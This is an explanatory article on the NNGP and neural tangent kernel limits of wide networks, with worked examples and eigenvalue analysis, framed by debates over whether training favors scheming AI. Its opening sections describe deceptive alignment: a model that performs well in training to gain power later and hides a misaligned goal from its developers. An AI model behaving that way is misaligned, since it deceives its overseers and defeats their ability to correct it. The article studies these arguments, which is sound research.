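# Infinite-Width Limits of Neural Networks as Models of What Training Favors, and Their Bearing on Scheming

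## Why a prior over functions matters to arguments about scheming

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing it through layers of simple units called neurons. The connections between neurons carry adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps, usually by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), so that the outputs move closer to the right ones on a set of examples. The width of a network, written N, is the number of neurons in a hidden layer, which is a layer between input and output. At ordinary widths, nobody can write down in advance what a network will learn. As N goes to infinity, the mathematics can become simple enough that a formula gives both the functions the network favors before training and its predictions afterwards.

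Theorists use these infinite-width limits to study why deep learning works. Writers on AI safety are interested in them because some arguments that advanced AI systems would deceive their developers depend on which solution training favors when several fit the data. An infinite-width limit gives an explicit answer to questions of that form. That answer may be wrong for real networks, and even a correct one may not cover everything the arguments need.

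*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) defines scheming, sometimes called deceptive alignment, as performing well in training as part of a strategy for getting power later, either for the AI system itself or for other AIs. A schemer has to understand that it is in training and what training rewards, care about consequences beyond the episode (the stretch of time over which training puts direct pressure on its behavior), and aim at reward because it expects this to bring power. For instance, a system that wants gold coins over all future time might do exactly what its developers reward until it is free to pursue coins in its own way. Carlsmith contrasts schemers with "training saints", which want the thing the developers reward, and with systems that want the reward itself. Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25% for goal-directed systems that are sophisticated enough to scheme and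 trained by baseline methods.

### What the training data leave open

A finite set of examples does not determine what a learner should do with an input it has never seen. Three yes-or-no inputs have eight possible combinations. If the output is also yes or no, a training set that covers six combinations leaves two open, and four different functions fit the data perfectly. With 30 such inputs and a million examples, more than a billion combinations stay open, and the number of perfectly fitting functions is 2 raised to the number of open combinations.

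When more than one function fits the training data, something besides the data must determine which one a learning method chooses. In 1980, Tom Mitchell called this bias and defined it as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples (quoted in *Deep Learning in Astrophysics*, 2025). He also proved that a learner with no such bias cannot do better than memorization. The usual term now is inductive bias. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) separates hard restrictions on what a model can represent from soft biases, which favor some functions without ruling any out. Soft biases matter most here because large networks can represent an enormous range of functions, including many that nobody would want.

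The standard example comes from a video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin, which earns 10. In training the coin was always at the right end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same reward. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

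The reward function was correct throughout, and the agent was capable. The training data were consistent with both goals, and the agent learned "go right" because of its inductive bias. In another of the team's experiments, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, following color over shape even though nothing in the rewards favored color.

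More varied training data can fix the coin problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, replicated the original failure and found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level later collected coins anywhere.

Scheming is harder to fix by adding training cases, which is why inductive bias matters so much in the debate. The coin agent pursued its wrong goal openly, so one test with a displaced coin exposed it. A competent schemer would notice that its developers wanted the coin and would fetch it. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) starts from this point and argues that even if developers train on every tricky case they can devise, a deceptive model and an honestly aligned one behave alike in training,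 so inductive bias must decide between them. This is slightly too strong, because a schemer has to do extra reasoning, which might lose it some reward, as Hubinger and Carlsmith both discuss. But if the loss is small, training behavior still does little to separate the two models.

### Priors, kernels and Gaussian processes

A prior over functions is the probability a learning method gives to each input-output function before it sees data, and it quantifies the method's soft inductive bias. For a neural network, a natural candidate is the distribution of functions it computes when its weights are drawn at random, as they are before training starts. A function turns up more often the more weight settings produce it, so one that needs a rare coincidence among the weights will hardly ever turn up.

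Conditioning on the data turns the prior into a posterior, the probability of each function once the data are in. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in the chapter *Regression* of their textbook on Gaussian processes, offer a picture of the step: draw functions from the prior and reject every one that disagrees with the observations. The survivors follow the posterior. The procedure would be hopelessly slow on a computer, but it makes one thing plain. If two functions f and g both fit the data exactly, both survive, and the data do nothing to their relative standing:

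P(f | data) / P(g | data) = P(f) / P(g)

For a learner that works this way, the odds after training between "get the coin" and "go to the end" equal the prior odds. The same would hold for a schemer and a training saint whose behavior matched on every training input.

Most priors over functions are impossible to calculate with, but Gaussian processes are the main exception. A Gaussian process (GP) is a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, meaning they follow a bell curve with one dimension per input. If the average function is zero, as is conventional, the kernel k(x, x′) determines the rest of the distribution. The kernel gives the covariance between the outputs at x and x′, and a large value means that the two outputs tend to rise and fall together.

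A common choice is the squared exponential kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−½|x − x′|²). It is close to 1 for neighboring inputs and close to 0 for distant ones, so functions drawn from a prior with this kernel look smooth. Other kernels make other functions likely, so the choice of kernel determines the inductive bias.

Prediction takes one line of algebra. Write X for the n training inputs and y for the list of their targets. Let K be the n-by-n table of kernel values between every pair of training inputs, and let k(x, X) be the row of kernel values between a new input x and each training input. If the observations contain no noise, the posterior mean at x is

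f̄(x) = k(x, X) K⁻¹ y

The prediction is a weighted sum of the training targets. Targets at inputs with a high covariance with x tend to count for more, and the inverse matrix K⁻¹ corrects for covariance among the training inputs, so that two near-duplicates do not count as independent evidence. Suppose the training inputs are 0 and 2, both with target 1, and the kernel is the squared exponential. The input x = 1 has a kernel value of 0.61 with each. Adding the two targets with those weights would give 1.21, but the two training points also have a covariance of 0.14 with each other, and correcting for it lowers the prediction to 1.07. Far from the data, the prior almost entirely determines the prediction, so at x = 10 the prediction is practically zero, the prior mean.

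If the targets contain noise of variance σ², K + σ²I replaces K in the formula, where I is the identity matrix, and the prediction no longer has to pass exactly through every training point. The GP's predictive variance at x is k(x, x) − k(x, X) K⁻¹ k(X, x), which depends on where the training inputs lie but not on their targets.

We can also use a GP prior to score complete guesses about unseen cases. To do this, we add the new inputs to the training inputs, extend y with a proposed set of answers, and enlarge K to match. The prior density of the whole list is then proportional to exp(−½ yᵀK⁻¹y), so the guess with the smallest yᵀK⁻¹y is the most likely. The theory is tempting to people who worry about generalization because, given a kernel, they could calculate which of two behaviors training will produce. Infinitely wide networks have their own kernels, the NNGP kernel for a network at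 random initialization and the neural tangent kernel (NTK) for one trained by gradient descent.

### The priors behind the counting and simplicity arguments

Arguments that training would favor schemers rarely start from such a calculation. Carlsmith sets out the best known, the counting argument, using the example of a model rewarded for getting gold coins. A training saint has to want gold coins on the episode, and a reward seeker has to want reward on the episode. But a schemer can want paperclips over all time, or staples, or happiness, because nearly any ambitious long-term goal gives it a reason to seek high reward in training. According to the argument, there are therefore "more" schemers than non-schemers that get high reward, so, other things equal, we should expect SGD to select a schemer.

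Carlsmith does not fully trust that last step. It assumes that SGD picks evenly among individual models, but SGD may well prefer one class of models as a whole. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one and Bob prefers Mexican food, the count is a poor guide to where Bob ate. Training could also overcome a lopsided count. Suppose there were 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal, a ratio Carlsmith made up for illustration, and each step of gradient descent could halve the number of candidates. A hundred extra steps, a small number in a large training run, would cancel the advantage. Carlsmith keeps only a "hazy" version of the argument, in which the variety of goals that lead to scheming is reason to give the possibility substantial weight, but not a specific probability. Belrose and Pope reject even this version in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*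 (2024).

The simplicity argument compares the length of models' code instead of counting models. Hubinger treats a model as a program made up of a world model, a planning procedure, and an objective. Any capable model needs much the same world model and planning procedure, so only the objective can make one model's code shorter than another's. An aligned model's objective has to specify what the developers want, which may be complicated, or at least where to look for it. A schemer's objective can be the simplest possible long-term goal, so if training favors short programs, it favors the schemer. Carlsmith accepts that simplicity favors schemers but doubts that the effect is large. A schemer still has to understand what its developers want, so its code can be shorter only in the part that picks out a concept as its goal. On a rough estimate with 2⁵⁰ concepts to choose from, the difference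 is at most about 50 parameters in a model with a trillion.

The counting argument and the simplicity argument both need a probability distribution over the models that training might produce, and both assume one instead of deriving it. The counting argument spreads probability evenly over goals, although the space of goals has no natural unit to count by. The simplicity argument gives longer programs lower probability, although a program's length depends on the programming language. Program length is also a poor guide to what networks learn easily. *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation*, a 2022 post, notes that the parity function, which reports whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, takes a very short program but is hard for neural networks to learn. Saying that networks favor simplicity of some kind doesn't help unless we specify the measure, because *Solomonoff induction*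 (2026) observes that any predictor corresponds to some measure of description length. A prior derived from the architecture and random weights of a real network would supply that measure without anyone having to choose a language. It might also give the size of any bias toward deception, which affects how hard the bias would be to correct. Hubinger thinks that ten bits of bias would be easy to overcome and that ten thousand might require developers to rebuild their training methods from the ground up.

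### Three views of the infinite-width priors

Researchers disagree about whether infinite-width limits provide that prior. One view is that they largely do, because training adds little bias of its own. Chris Mingard and collaborators propose that SGD picks a function roughly as one would by drawing random weights until a draw fits the data. Carlsmith applies this hypothesis to scheming and notes that, if it holds, only the prior and the fit matter, not the path training takes through the space of models. For a very wide network under standard scaling, that prior is the NNGP.

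The opposing view is that these priors are unsuitable because they leave out feature learning, the change in a network's hidden layers toward representations that suit the task. In the kernel regime, also called lazy training, a network behaves like its linear approximation around its starting weights, and its hidden layers learn no new representations. Real networks seem to owe much of their success to feature learning, so a prior that leaves it out may not describe them.

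A third approach keeps the infinite width but changes the scaling. In the mean-field limit, the output is an average over the N neurons, scaled by 1/N, and the hidden neurons do change with the data. In *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, Vaintrob and Hänni (2026) stress that which functions count as complex depends on the limit. Kernel methods provably need more than polynomially many samples to learn parities, though small networks can compute them. The mean-field learner that Vaintrob and Hänni study can learn from polynomially many samples exactly the targets that polynomial-size networks can represent. Because different infinite-width limits give different priors, a conclusion about scheming drawn from one limit may fail in another.

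Much of the dispute depends on how far, if at all, trained networks leave the kernel regime, which is an empirical question. If they stay close to it, the frozen-features objection is much weaker.

People also disagree about whether a prior that favors smooth functions makes schemers unlikely. The familiar kernels favor functions that change gradually, while a schemer seems to change abruptly, behaving well until it can safely stop. But smoothness depends on a kernel's measure of which inputs are similar, and a situation that offers a real chance at power may differ a great deal from anything in training. A smooth function could therefore behave well in training and badly in that situation.

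The last disagreement is over whether a prior over functions can tell us anything about internal goals. Scheming is a claim about why a system behaves as it does, while a function specifies only the output for each input. A schemer and a saint would presumably differ on some inputs, where defecting would serve the schemer's goals, so a prior over functions could in principle tell them apart. But someone would first have to identify which functions belong to schemers. *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* computed an explicit prior for a small network but went no further, because it found no way to express "is this network deceptive?" in terms of the sine waves into which the kernel had split the functions.

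## How an infinitely wide network becomes a Gaussian process or a kernel method

Both the NNGP and the NTK start from a network with random weights. The simplest case has one hidden layer and a single output:

f(x) = (1/√N) Σⱼ vⱼ φ(wⱼ·x)

Neuron j multiplies the input x by its incoming weights wⱼ, applies a fixed nonlinear function φ (the activation function) and contributes the result to the output with weight vⱼ. All the weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1. A common choice of φ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

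### Random networks as Gaussian processes

Radford Neal showed in the 1990s that the random function f becomes a Gaussian process as N grows. The network's outputs at any finite set of inputs form a vector, which is the sum of N vectors, one from each neuron. These N vectors are independent because the neurons' weights are, and they all have the same distribution with mean zero. The central limit theorem implies that their sum, divided by √N, approaches a joint Gaussian as long as they have finite variance. Because this holds for every finite set of inputs, the limit of f is a Gaussian process.

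The mean is zero, so only the kernel is left to find. The product f(x)f(x′) is a double sum over pairs of neurons, (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ vᵢvⱼ φ(wᵢ·x) φ(wⱼ·x′). Pairs of different neurons average to zero because vᵢ and vⱼ are independent with mean zero. The remaining N terms have equal averages, the 1/N cancels their number, and

K(x, x′) = E[φ(w·x) φ(w·x′)]

where E is the average over random w. Two inputs have strongly linked outputs if the same random neurons tend to respond to both.

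The Gaussian limit depends on the factor 1/√N. Without it, the output's variance would grow in proportion to N. With the mean-field scaling, which uses 1/N instead, a random network's output would shrink to zero as N grows, so there would be no Gaussian prior of this kind.

Deeper networks need the same argument once per layer. Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, worked out the resulting recursion. Let d be the number of coordinates in the input, σ_w² the variance of the weights before the division by width, and σ_b² the variance of the biases, which are constants added to each neuron's input. Then

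K₀(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² (x·x′)/d

K_l(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² E[φ(u) φ(u′)]

where u and u′ are a Gaussian pair with mean zero, variances K_(l−1)(x, x) and K_(l−1)(x′, x′), and covariance K_(l−1)(x, x′). The recursion needs only those three numbers from the layer below, however wide the layers are. For ReLU the average has a closed form. If θ is the angle whose cosine is the correlation between u and u′, then

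E[φ(u) φ(u′)] = (1/2π) √(K_(l−1)(x, x) K_(l−1)(x′, x′)) [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ]

The recursion shows that depth alters the prior. In a ReLU network without biases, setting σ_w² = 2 in each layer after the first keeps the variance constant from one layer to the next. Two perpendicular inputs start with a correlation of 0. The outputs of a random network at those inputs have a correlation of 0.318 with one hidden layer, 0.494 with two, and 0.605 with three. A deep random network of this type is therefore unlikely to separate the two inputs sharply.

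The layer-by-layer argument assumes that each layer receives exactly Gaussian inputs, which is only true once the layer below is infinitely wide. Lee and Bahri's team got around this by taking the widths to infinity one layer at a time, but real networks aren't built that way. Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, proved that the limit also holds when all the layers widen together, even at different rates. They required φ to be continuous and to grow at most linearly, a condition that ReLU and nearly every other activation function in use satisfies. According to Bahri, Hanin and colleagues (2023), in *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width*, the result extends to convolutional networks and to attention layers, the central component of language models, with a different recursion for each type of layer.

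Matthews and colleagues tested how closely finite networks match the infinite-width limit, using networks with three hidden layers of only 50 neurons each. They placed the random-weight prior on these networks, approximated the posterior by lengthy random sampling, and compared it with exact GP regression. The two were close on five of six small data sets. On the sixth, which concerned the water resistance of yacht hulls, they disagreed, and the finite network predicted better. The yacht data had six input dimensions, the most of any of the data sets, so the agreement on the others may not carry over to images or text, which have many more. People like the limit because the GP calculation is much faster. On one set of 100 points, the sampling took 44 hours on ten processor cores, and the GP calculation took seconds.

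The Gaussian approximation gets worse as a network gets deeper. For networks without a nonlinearity, Bahri and colleagues calculate that after l layers of N neurons each, the fourth moment of a neuron's input exceeds its Gaussian value by a fraction of about 2l/N. The excess is about 2% for ten layers of 1,000 neurons and 20% for ten layers of 100. General bounds for nonlinear networks have come more slowly. *Quantitative Gaussian-Process limits of Tensor Programs* (2026) extends them to a broad family of architectures, but *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence* (2026) still describes the theory of convergence rates as less developed than the theory of the limit itself.

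### Training as regression with a fixed kernel

So far nothing has trained the network. Let θ now stand for the list of all its weights, and let ∇f(x) be the gradient of the output at x, meaning the list of rates at which that output changes as each weight changes. Suppose the loss is half the sum of squared errors on the training examples. Gradient flow is gradient descent with steps so small that training becomes continuous, and it moves the weights according to

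dθ/dt = −η Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)

where η is the learning rate. What we want to know is how the outputs move. By the chain rule, the output at any input x changes at the rate ∇f(x)·dθ/dt, so

df(x)/dt = −η Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), with Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′)

Θ is the neural tangent kernel. Θ(x, xᵢ) measures how much correcting the error at a training input xᵢ also changes the output at x. Training on xᵢ moves the outputs at x and xᵢ in the same direction if their gradients with respect to the network's parameters point in similar directions, and leaves the output at x unchanged if those gradients are perpendicular.

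This equation is exact for a network of any width, but on its own it solves nothing, because the gradients depend on the weights and Θ changes as the weights do. The way out is to replace the network by its linear approximation around the starting weights θ₀:

f_lin(x) = f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x)·(θ − θ₀)

Here f₀ is the function the network computed before training. The approximation is linear in the weights only. As a function of x it can be as curved as the original network. Its gradient is always ∇f₀(x), so Θ keeps its starting value, and the training errors obey a linear differential equation with a known solution. Write Θ without arguments for the table of kernel values between training inputs, as K was in the GP formula. Then the outputs on the training set at time t are

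f_t(X) = y + exp(−ηΘt) (f₀(X) − y)

The matrix exponential shrinks the initial errors toward zero, faster for some patterns of error than for others. At a new input x, the end result is

f_∞(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ⁻¹ (y − f₀(X))

This is the GP regression formula again, with Θ as the kernel, except that the network starts from a random function f₀ and the regression fits f₀'s errors.

The derivation is useful only if networks follow their linear approximations, and Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) proved in *Neural Tangent Kernel* that they do at infinite width. Their first theorem states that, at random initialization, Θ converges to a fixed kernel as width grows. This kernel depends on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the starting weights, but not on the particular weights drawn. Their second theorem states that Θ keeps that value during training over any finite period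 in which the total push from the errors stays bounded, a condition that squared loss meets. Each neuron changes by a vanishing amount, but together these changes move the output enough to fit the data.

Jacot and colleagues' proof assumes a smooth activation function, which ReLU is not, though they thought the assumption probably unnecessary. It also takes the layers to infinite width one at a time. In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) widen all the layers together and bound the error. If the learning rate is below a critical value and the amount of data stays fixed as the width N grows, the gap between the network and its linear approximation is at most of order 1/√N throughout training. In their experiments, the gap grew with larger data sets, and wider networks were needed to close it again.

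For deep networks the limiting kernel has its own recursion, which starts from Θ₀ = K₀:

Θ_l(x, x′) = K_l(x, x′) + σ_w² E[φ′(u) φ′(u′)] Θ_(l−1)(x, x′)

where φ′ is the slope of φ, and u and u′ are the same Gaussian pair as before. The first term comes from the weights of the last layer and is simply the NNGP kernel. The second comes from all the earlier layers. So if we froze every layer but the last and trained only that one, the tangent kernel would be the NNGP kernel. The two priors differ because ordinary training also adjusts the rest of the network.

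### Two training points, worked through

Take a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases, and multiply its output by √2 to keep the numbers tidy:

f(x) = √(2/N) Σⱼ vⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x)

If all inputs have length 1, both kernels depend only on the angle θ between two inputs and can be calculated by hand. From here on, u stands for cos θ rather than a Gaussian variable.

The gradient with respect to vⱼ is √(2/N) max(0, wⱼ·x). Multiplying these gradients for x and x′ and summing over neurons gives the NNGP kernel, which the closed form above turns into

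κ₁(u) = [u(π − θ) + √(1 − u²)] / π

The gradient with respect to wⱼ is √(2/N) vⱼ x if the neuron is active at x, meaning that wⱼ·x is positive, and zero otherwise. The product for x and x′ therefore counts only neurons that are active at both. A random wⱼ is active at both with probability (π − θ)/2π, because it has to point into the overlap of two half-spaces. With x·x′ = u and the average of vⱼ² equal to 1, the first layer contributes uκ₀(u), where κ₀(u) = (π − θ)/π. The NTK is the sum of the two contributions:

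Θ(u) = uκ₀(u) + κ₁(u)

Bietti and Mairal (2019) give the same formula in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, and *First Learn, Then Memorize* (2026) uses it for experiments on image-generating models. At u = 0.5 the angle is π/3, so κ₀ = 2/3 and the first layer contributes 0.3333. The last layer contributes 0.3333 + 0.8660/π = 0.6090, for a total of 0.9423. The other values are calculated the same way.

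| Cosine u | κ₀(u) | NNGP kernel κ₁(u) | NTK Θ(u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 2.0000 |
| 0.8 | 0.7952 | 0.8271 | 1.4633 |
| 0.6 | 0.7048 | 0.6775 | 1.1004 |
| 0.5 | 0.6667 | 0.6090 | 0.9423 |
| 0 | 0.5000 | 0.3183 | 0.3183 |

The two kernels agree at u = 0 because the first layer's contribution is proportional to u.

Now suppose we train on two perpendicular inputs, x₁ with target +1 and x₂ with target −1, and want the output at x = 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂. This point also has length 1, since 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. Its cosines with x₁ and x₂ are 0.8 and 0.6, so it lies somewhat closer to the positive example.

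The regression formula needs Θ⁻¹y, the pair of numbers that Θ turns into (1, −1). By symmetry the pair has the form (a, −a). The first row of Θ then requires 2a − 0.3183a = 1, so a = 1/1.6817. The prediction is

(1.4633 − 1.1004) / 1.6817 = 0.3629 / 1.6817 ≈ 0.216

For the NNGP the same steps use the other column:

(0.8271 − 0.6775) / (1 − 0.3183) = 0.1496 / 0.6817 ≈ 0.219

Both answers are averages over random starting weights. They are close to each other and to 0.2, the answer a purely linear rule would give (0.8 − 0.6). The NTK's larger values don't affect this comparison, because doubling every entry of a kernel doubles both the numerator and the denominator. Only a kernel's shape affects a noiseless prediction, and with two training points the difference in shape between these two kernels matters little.

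The average output starts at zero, so the average errors at x₁ and x₂ are initially equal and opposite. During training, both shrink exponentially at the rate 1.6817η. At ηt = 1, about 18.6% of each error remains, so the average outputs at the training inputs are ±0.814. The average output at x is then 0.176, and it converges to 0.216 as training continues.

Which of the two answers an actual wide network approaches depends on whether the factor 1/√N is in the network's formula or in the scale of its starting weights. Most practitioners put it in the starting weights, which gives the same random functions but different gradients. Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2025), in *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization*, show that in this setup, with the same learning rate for all weights, the first layer does not train in the infinite-width limit. In our example only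 the output weights would then learn, the tangent kernel would be κ₁, and the answer would be 0.219. Separate learning rates for the two layers can restore 0.216.

### What kind of prior each limit gives

The NNGP is a true prior. It is the distribution over functions that results from randomly drawing the weights of an infinitely wide network, and the GP formula conditions this distribution exactly on the data.

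Some training procedures produce the same posterior. Lee and Xiao's team point out that if we start from random weights and train only the last layer, each trained network is one draw from the NNGP posterior. Another procedure, Langevin training, adds random noise to gradient descent and pulls the weights toward the prior. Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lecture notes* that Bayesian inference describes networks trained this way long enough for their weights to settle into a stable distribution. Developers don't normally train networks in either of these ways.

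With ordinary training of all the layers, the average trained network across many random starts computes Θ(x, X)Θ⁻¹y, which is the posterior mean of a GP with the NTK as its kernel. But the trained networks are not generally samples from that GP's posterior, because the formula for f_∞ combines two kernels. The starting function f₀ is a draw from the NNGP, with kernel K, while the corrections to it use Θ. A posterior would need the same kernel in both places. Lee, Xiao and colleagues conclude that gradient descent on all the layers does not, in general, sample from the posterior of any probabilistic model. The exceptions are cases where K and Θ are multiples of each other, as in a network without biases or nonlinearity.

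The two-point example shows how much this matters. The NTK prediction at x gives the first target a weight of 0.661 and the second a weight of 0.445, and 0.661 − 0.445 = 0.216. A single trained network therefore ends at

f_∞(x) = 0.216 + f₀(x) − 0.661 f₀(x₁) − 0.445 f₀(x₂)

The last three terms are what remains of the random initialization. Their combined variance under the NNGP kernel is 0.126. If training sampled from the posterior of a GP with the NTK as its kernel, the variance would instead be 2 − (0.661 × 1.4633 + 0.445 × 1.1004), or about 0.543. Part of that gap comes from the NTK's larger scale, but halving the NTK to match the NNGP's prior variance would still give a variance of 0.272.

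| At the test point | Mean | Variance | Chance of a negative output |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNGP posterior | 0.219 | 0.125 | 27% |
| Networks trained on all layers | 0.216 | 0.126 | 27% |
| Posterior of a GP with the NTK as kernel | 0.216 | 0.543 | 38% |

If a negative output at x is the bad generalization, the last column shows how often training goes wrong. Mistaking the NTK for an ordinary Bayesian prior would give the right average output but overstate the frequency of the bad outcome by about eleven percentage points.

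The near-match between the first two rows is specific to this small example. Lee, Xiao and colleagues trained 100 networks, each with three hidden layers of 8,192 neurons, on 128 examples. The mean and spread of the networks' outputs followed the NTK formulas throughout training, but ended up noticeably different from the NNGP posterior.

*Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) traces the mismatch to missing variance. The NTK contains a term for the weights before the last layer, but the starting function has no randomness to match it. The paper adds a suitable random function to each network and keeps that function fixed during training, so that the sum starts with kernel Θ. Training then samples from the NTK posterior. The paper also proves that these modified ensembles make more cautious predictions than ordinary ones, which fits the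 larger variance in the example.

Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues show that a single trained network can still be interpreted as Bayesian if the prior mean is the network's own starting function. The trained network then equals the posterior mean of a GP with that prior mean and no noise in the targets. They also prove that adding a penalty of (β/2)|θ − θ₀|² for moving away from the starting weights has the same effect on the prediction as target noise of variance β. In the example, β = 0.5 would lower the average prediction from 0.216 to 0.3629/2.1817, or 0.166.

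The two priors therefore support different conclusions about what training favors. If schemers start out a thousand times less likely than another candidate and both fit the data, that ratio carries over unchanged to the trained network under NNGP inference, but not under NTK training. As Bietti and Mairal note, gradient descent in the NTK regime finds the fit with the smallest norm, which is the kernel's measure of a function's complexity. The average network computes this fit. How often individual networks differ from it depends on f₀, and therefore also on the NNGP kernel.

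## Which functions the kernel priors favor

A kernel is a table of covariances, and it is hard to tell from the table which functions the kernel favors. It is easier to tell after splitting the kernel into patterns that vary independently, which is the usual approach. The two-point example has two such patterns. In its NTK table, each training input has variance 2, and the covariance between them is 0.3183. Multiplying the table by (1, 1), the pattern in which both outputs are equal, gives 2.3183 times the same pattern. Multiplying it by (1, −1), the pattern in which the outputs are opposite, gives 1.6817 times that pattern. The patterns are the table's eigenvectors, and 2.3183 and 1.6817 are their eigenvalues. The targets in the example were +1 and −1, which match the second pattern, so the errors shrank at the rate 1.6817η.

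### What an eigenvalue controls

Over a whole distribution of inputs, functions take the place of vectors. An eigenfunction ψᵢ is a function that the kernel only rescales: averaging K(x, x′)ψᵢ(x′) over all inputs x′ gives λᵢψᵢ(x), where λᵢ is the eigenvalue. Different eigenfunctions are uncorrelated, and by convention each has a mean square of 1. Together they rebuild the kernel:

K(x, x′) = Σᵢ λᵢ ψᵢ(x) ψᵢ(x′)

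As Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, point out, a draw from the Gaussian process is then

f(x) = Σᵢ √λᵢ ωᵢ ψᵢ(x)

where the ωᵢ are independent standard normal numbers. So λᵢ is the prior variance of pattern i. If one eigenvalue dwarfs the rest, nearly every random function looks like that one eigenfunction. A function with coefficients aᵢ has squared norm Σ aᵢ²/λᵢ, so gradient descent in the NTK regime, which finds the fit with the smallest norm, uses patterns with small eigenvalues only as far as the data force it to.

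The eigenvalues of the NTK also set the speed of learning. If the training examples cover the whole input distribution and the loss is an average over them, the error along ψᵢ shrinks as exp(−ηλᵢt), so a pattern with a hundredth of the eigenvalue takes a hundred times as long to learn. This difference in speed is called spectral bias. *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (2019) proves a version of it for finite networks in the kernel regime. Given enough width and data, these networks learn the large-eigenvalue part of the target first, and learning the rest takes more time, more examples and wider networks.

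The link to sample size is less obvious. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, take each eigenfunction in turn as the target and measure its learnability, the overlap between the target and the prediction. It is 0 if the kernel learns nothing about the pattern and 1 if it learns the pattern perfectly. They prove that with n noise-free examples and no penalty on the weights, the learnabilities of all the patterns add up to exactly n. They also derive an approximate formula for each share:

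learnability of pattern i = λᵢ / (λᵢ + c)

The constant c is the same for every pattern and is set so that the shares add up to n, the number of examples. Adding data lowers c, and the kernel learns a pattern once c falls well below that pattern's eigenvalue. Roughly speaking, n examples let the kernel learn the n patterns with the largest eigenvalues, so the ranking of patterns by eigenvalue determines which ones it learns first.

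### Frequency on the circle and the sphere

For inputs of length 1 with two coordinates, we can work out the whole list. The inputs lie on a circle, and the two kernels of the running example, κ₁ and Θ, depend only on the angle between inputs. Rotating both inputs together changes nothing, and the eigenfunctions of any kernel with this symmetry are sine and cosine waves. (The sine waves in *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* probably have a similar origin, since its inputs were evenly spaced along an interval.) A wave's frequency k is the number of times it oscillates around the circle, and its eigenvalue is the average of the kernel times cos kθ. For even k from 2 upward the integrals give

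NNGP: 4 / (π²(k² − 1)²)

NTK: (2k² + 6) / (π²(k² − 1)²)

| Frequency k | NNGP eigenvalue | NTK eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant) | 0.405 | 0.608 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.0450 | 0.158 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.00180 | 0.0171 |
| 10 | 0.0000414 | 0.00213 |
| 20 | 0.0000025 | 0.00051 |

The constant and the two slowest waves, the sine and cosine of frequency 1, account for 91% of the NNGP's variance and 80% of the NTK's. Doubling the frequency from 10 to 20 divides the NNGP eigenvalue by about 16 and the NTK eigenvalue by about 4. Under NTK training, a wave of frequency 20 takes around 300 times as long to learn as one of frequency 2. If only the last layer is trained, so that κ₁ is the tangent kernel, it takes nearly 18,000 times as long.

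The zeros at odd frequencies from 3 upward arise because the networks have no biases. A ReLU is half a linear function plus half an absolute value, so a sum of such neurons is always a linear function plus an even one. According to *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels* (2020), adding biases removes the zeros from the NTK.

With more input coordinates, the circle becomes a sphere and the waves become spherical harmonics, which also have a frequency k. Bietti and Mairal proved that for inputs with d coordinates, the nonzero NTK eigenvalues of this network fall as k^(−d) at high frequency, while the NNGP's fall as k^(−(d+2)). On the circle, where d = 2, these are the factors of 4 and 16 in the table. With ten coordinates, doubling a high frequency divides the NTK eigenvalue by about 1,000 and the NNGP eigenvalue by about 4,000. Each frequency also has more harmonics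 to learn, on the order of k^(d−2).

The two powers differ because κ₀ and κ₁ behave differently when two inputs nearly coincide. As the angle θ between the inputs grows from zero, κ₀ falls linearly, as 1 − θ/π, so it has a sharp kink at θ = 0. The kink comes from neurons that are active on one input but not the other, and it enters the NTK through the gradients of the first layer. κ₁ is much smoother there, and its first irregular term is proportional to θ³. Representing a sharp kink takes high frequencies, so the NTK gives those frequencies more variance.

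Adding layers to a fully connected ReLU network does not make it favor more intricate functions, because the powers governing eigenvalue decay stay the same. Bietti and Bach (2020), in *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes*, proved that each extra layer preserves the order of the kink and therefore the rate of decay. Depth only multiplies the eigenvalues by a constant. In their tests on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, NTK regression reached between 98.46% and 98.53% accuracy for every depth from two to five layers.

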